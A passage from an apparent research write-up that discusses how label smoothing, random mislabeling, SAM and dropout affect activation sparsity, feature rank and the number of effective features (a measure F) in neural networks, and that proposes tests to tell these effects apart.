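*Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports the closest result for label smoothing. On handwritten digits, label smoothing made the activations of the last hidden layer sparser, and most neurons fired mainly for one class. Training with randomly wrong labels had the same effect, but more strongly. This sparsity is a reason to expect fewer effective features, as are the tight class clusters and Kudo's finding that information about an unrelated digit disappears. But neurons are not features, and a layer with fewer active neurons per image could still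 use many features across the whole dataset.

The closest measurement for SAM comes from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, which reports that SAM lowers feature rank. Rank cannot exceed the number of neurons, so it cannot detect superposition. Telling whether SAM removes features or packs them closer together would require a measure such as F.

If label smoothing does not change which features a model learns, F should be about the same with and without it at matched accuracy and activation scale, while dropout should still lower F. Equal values of F would not prove that the features are the same, because a network can replace half its features without changing their number. Testing whether they are the same would also require a shared autoencoder.
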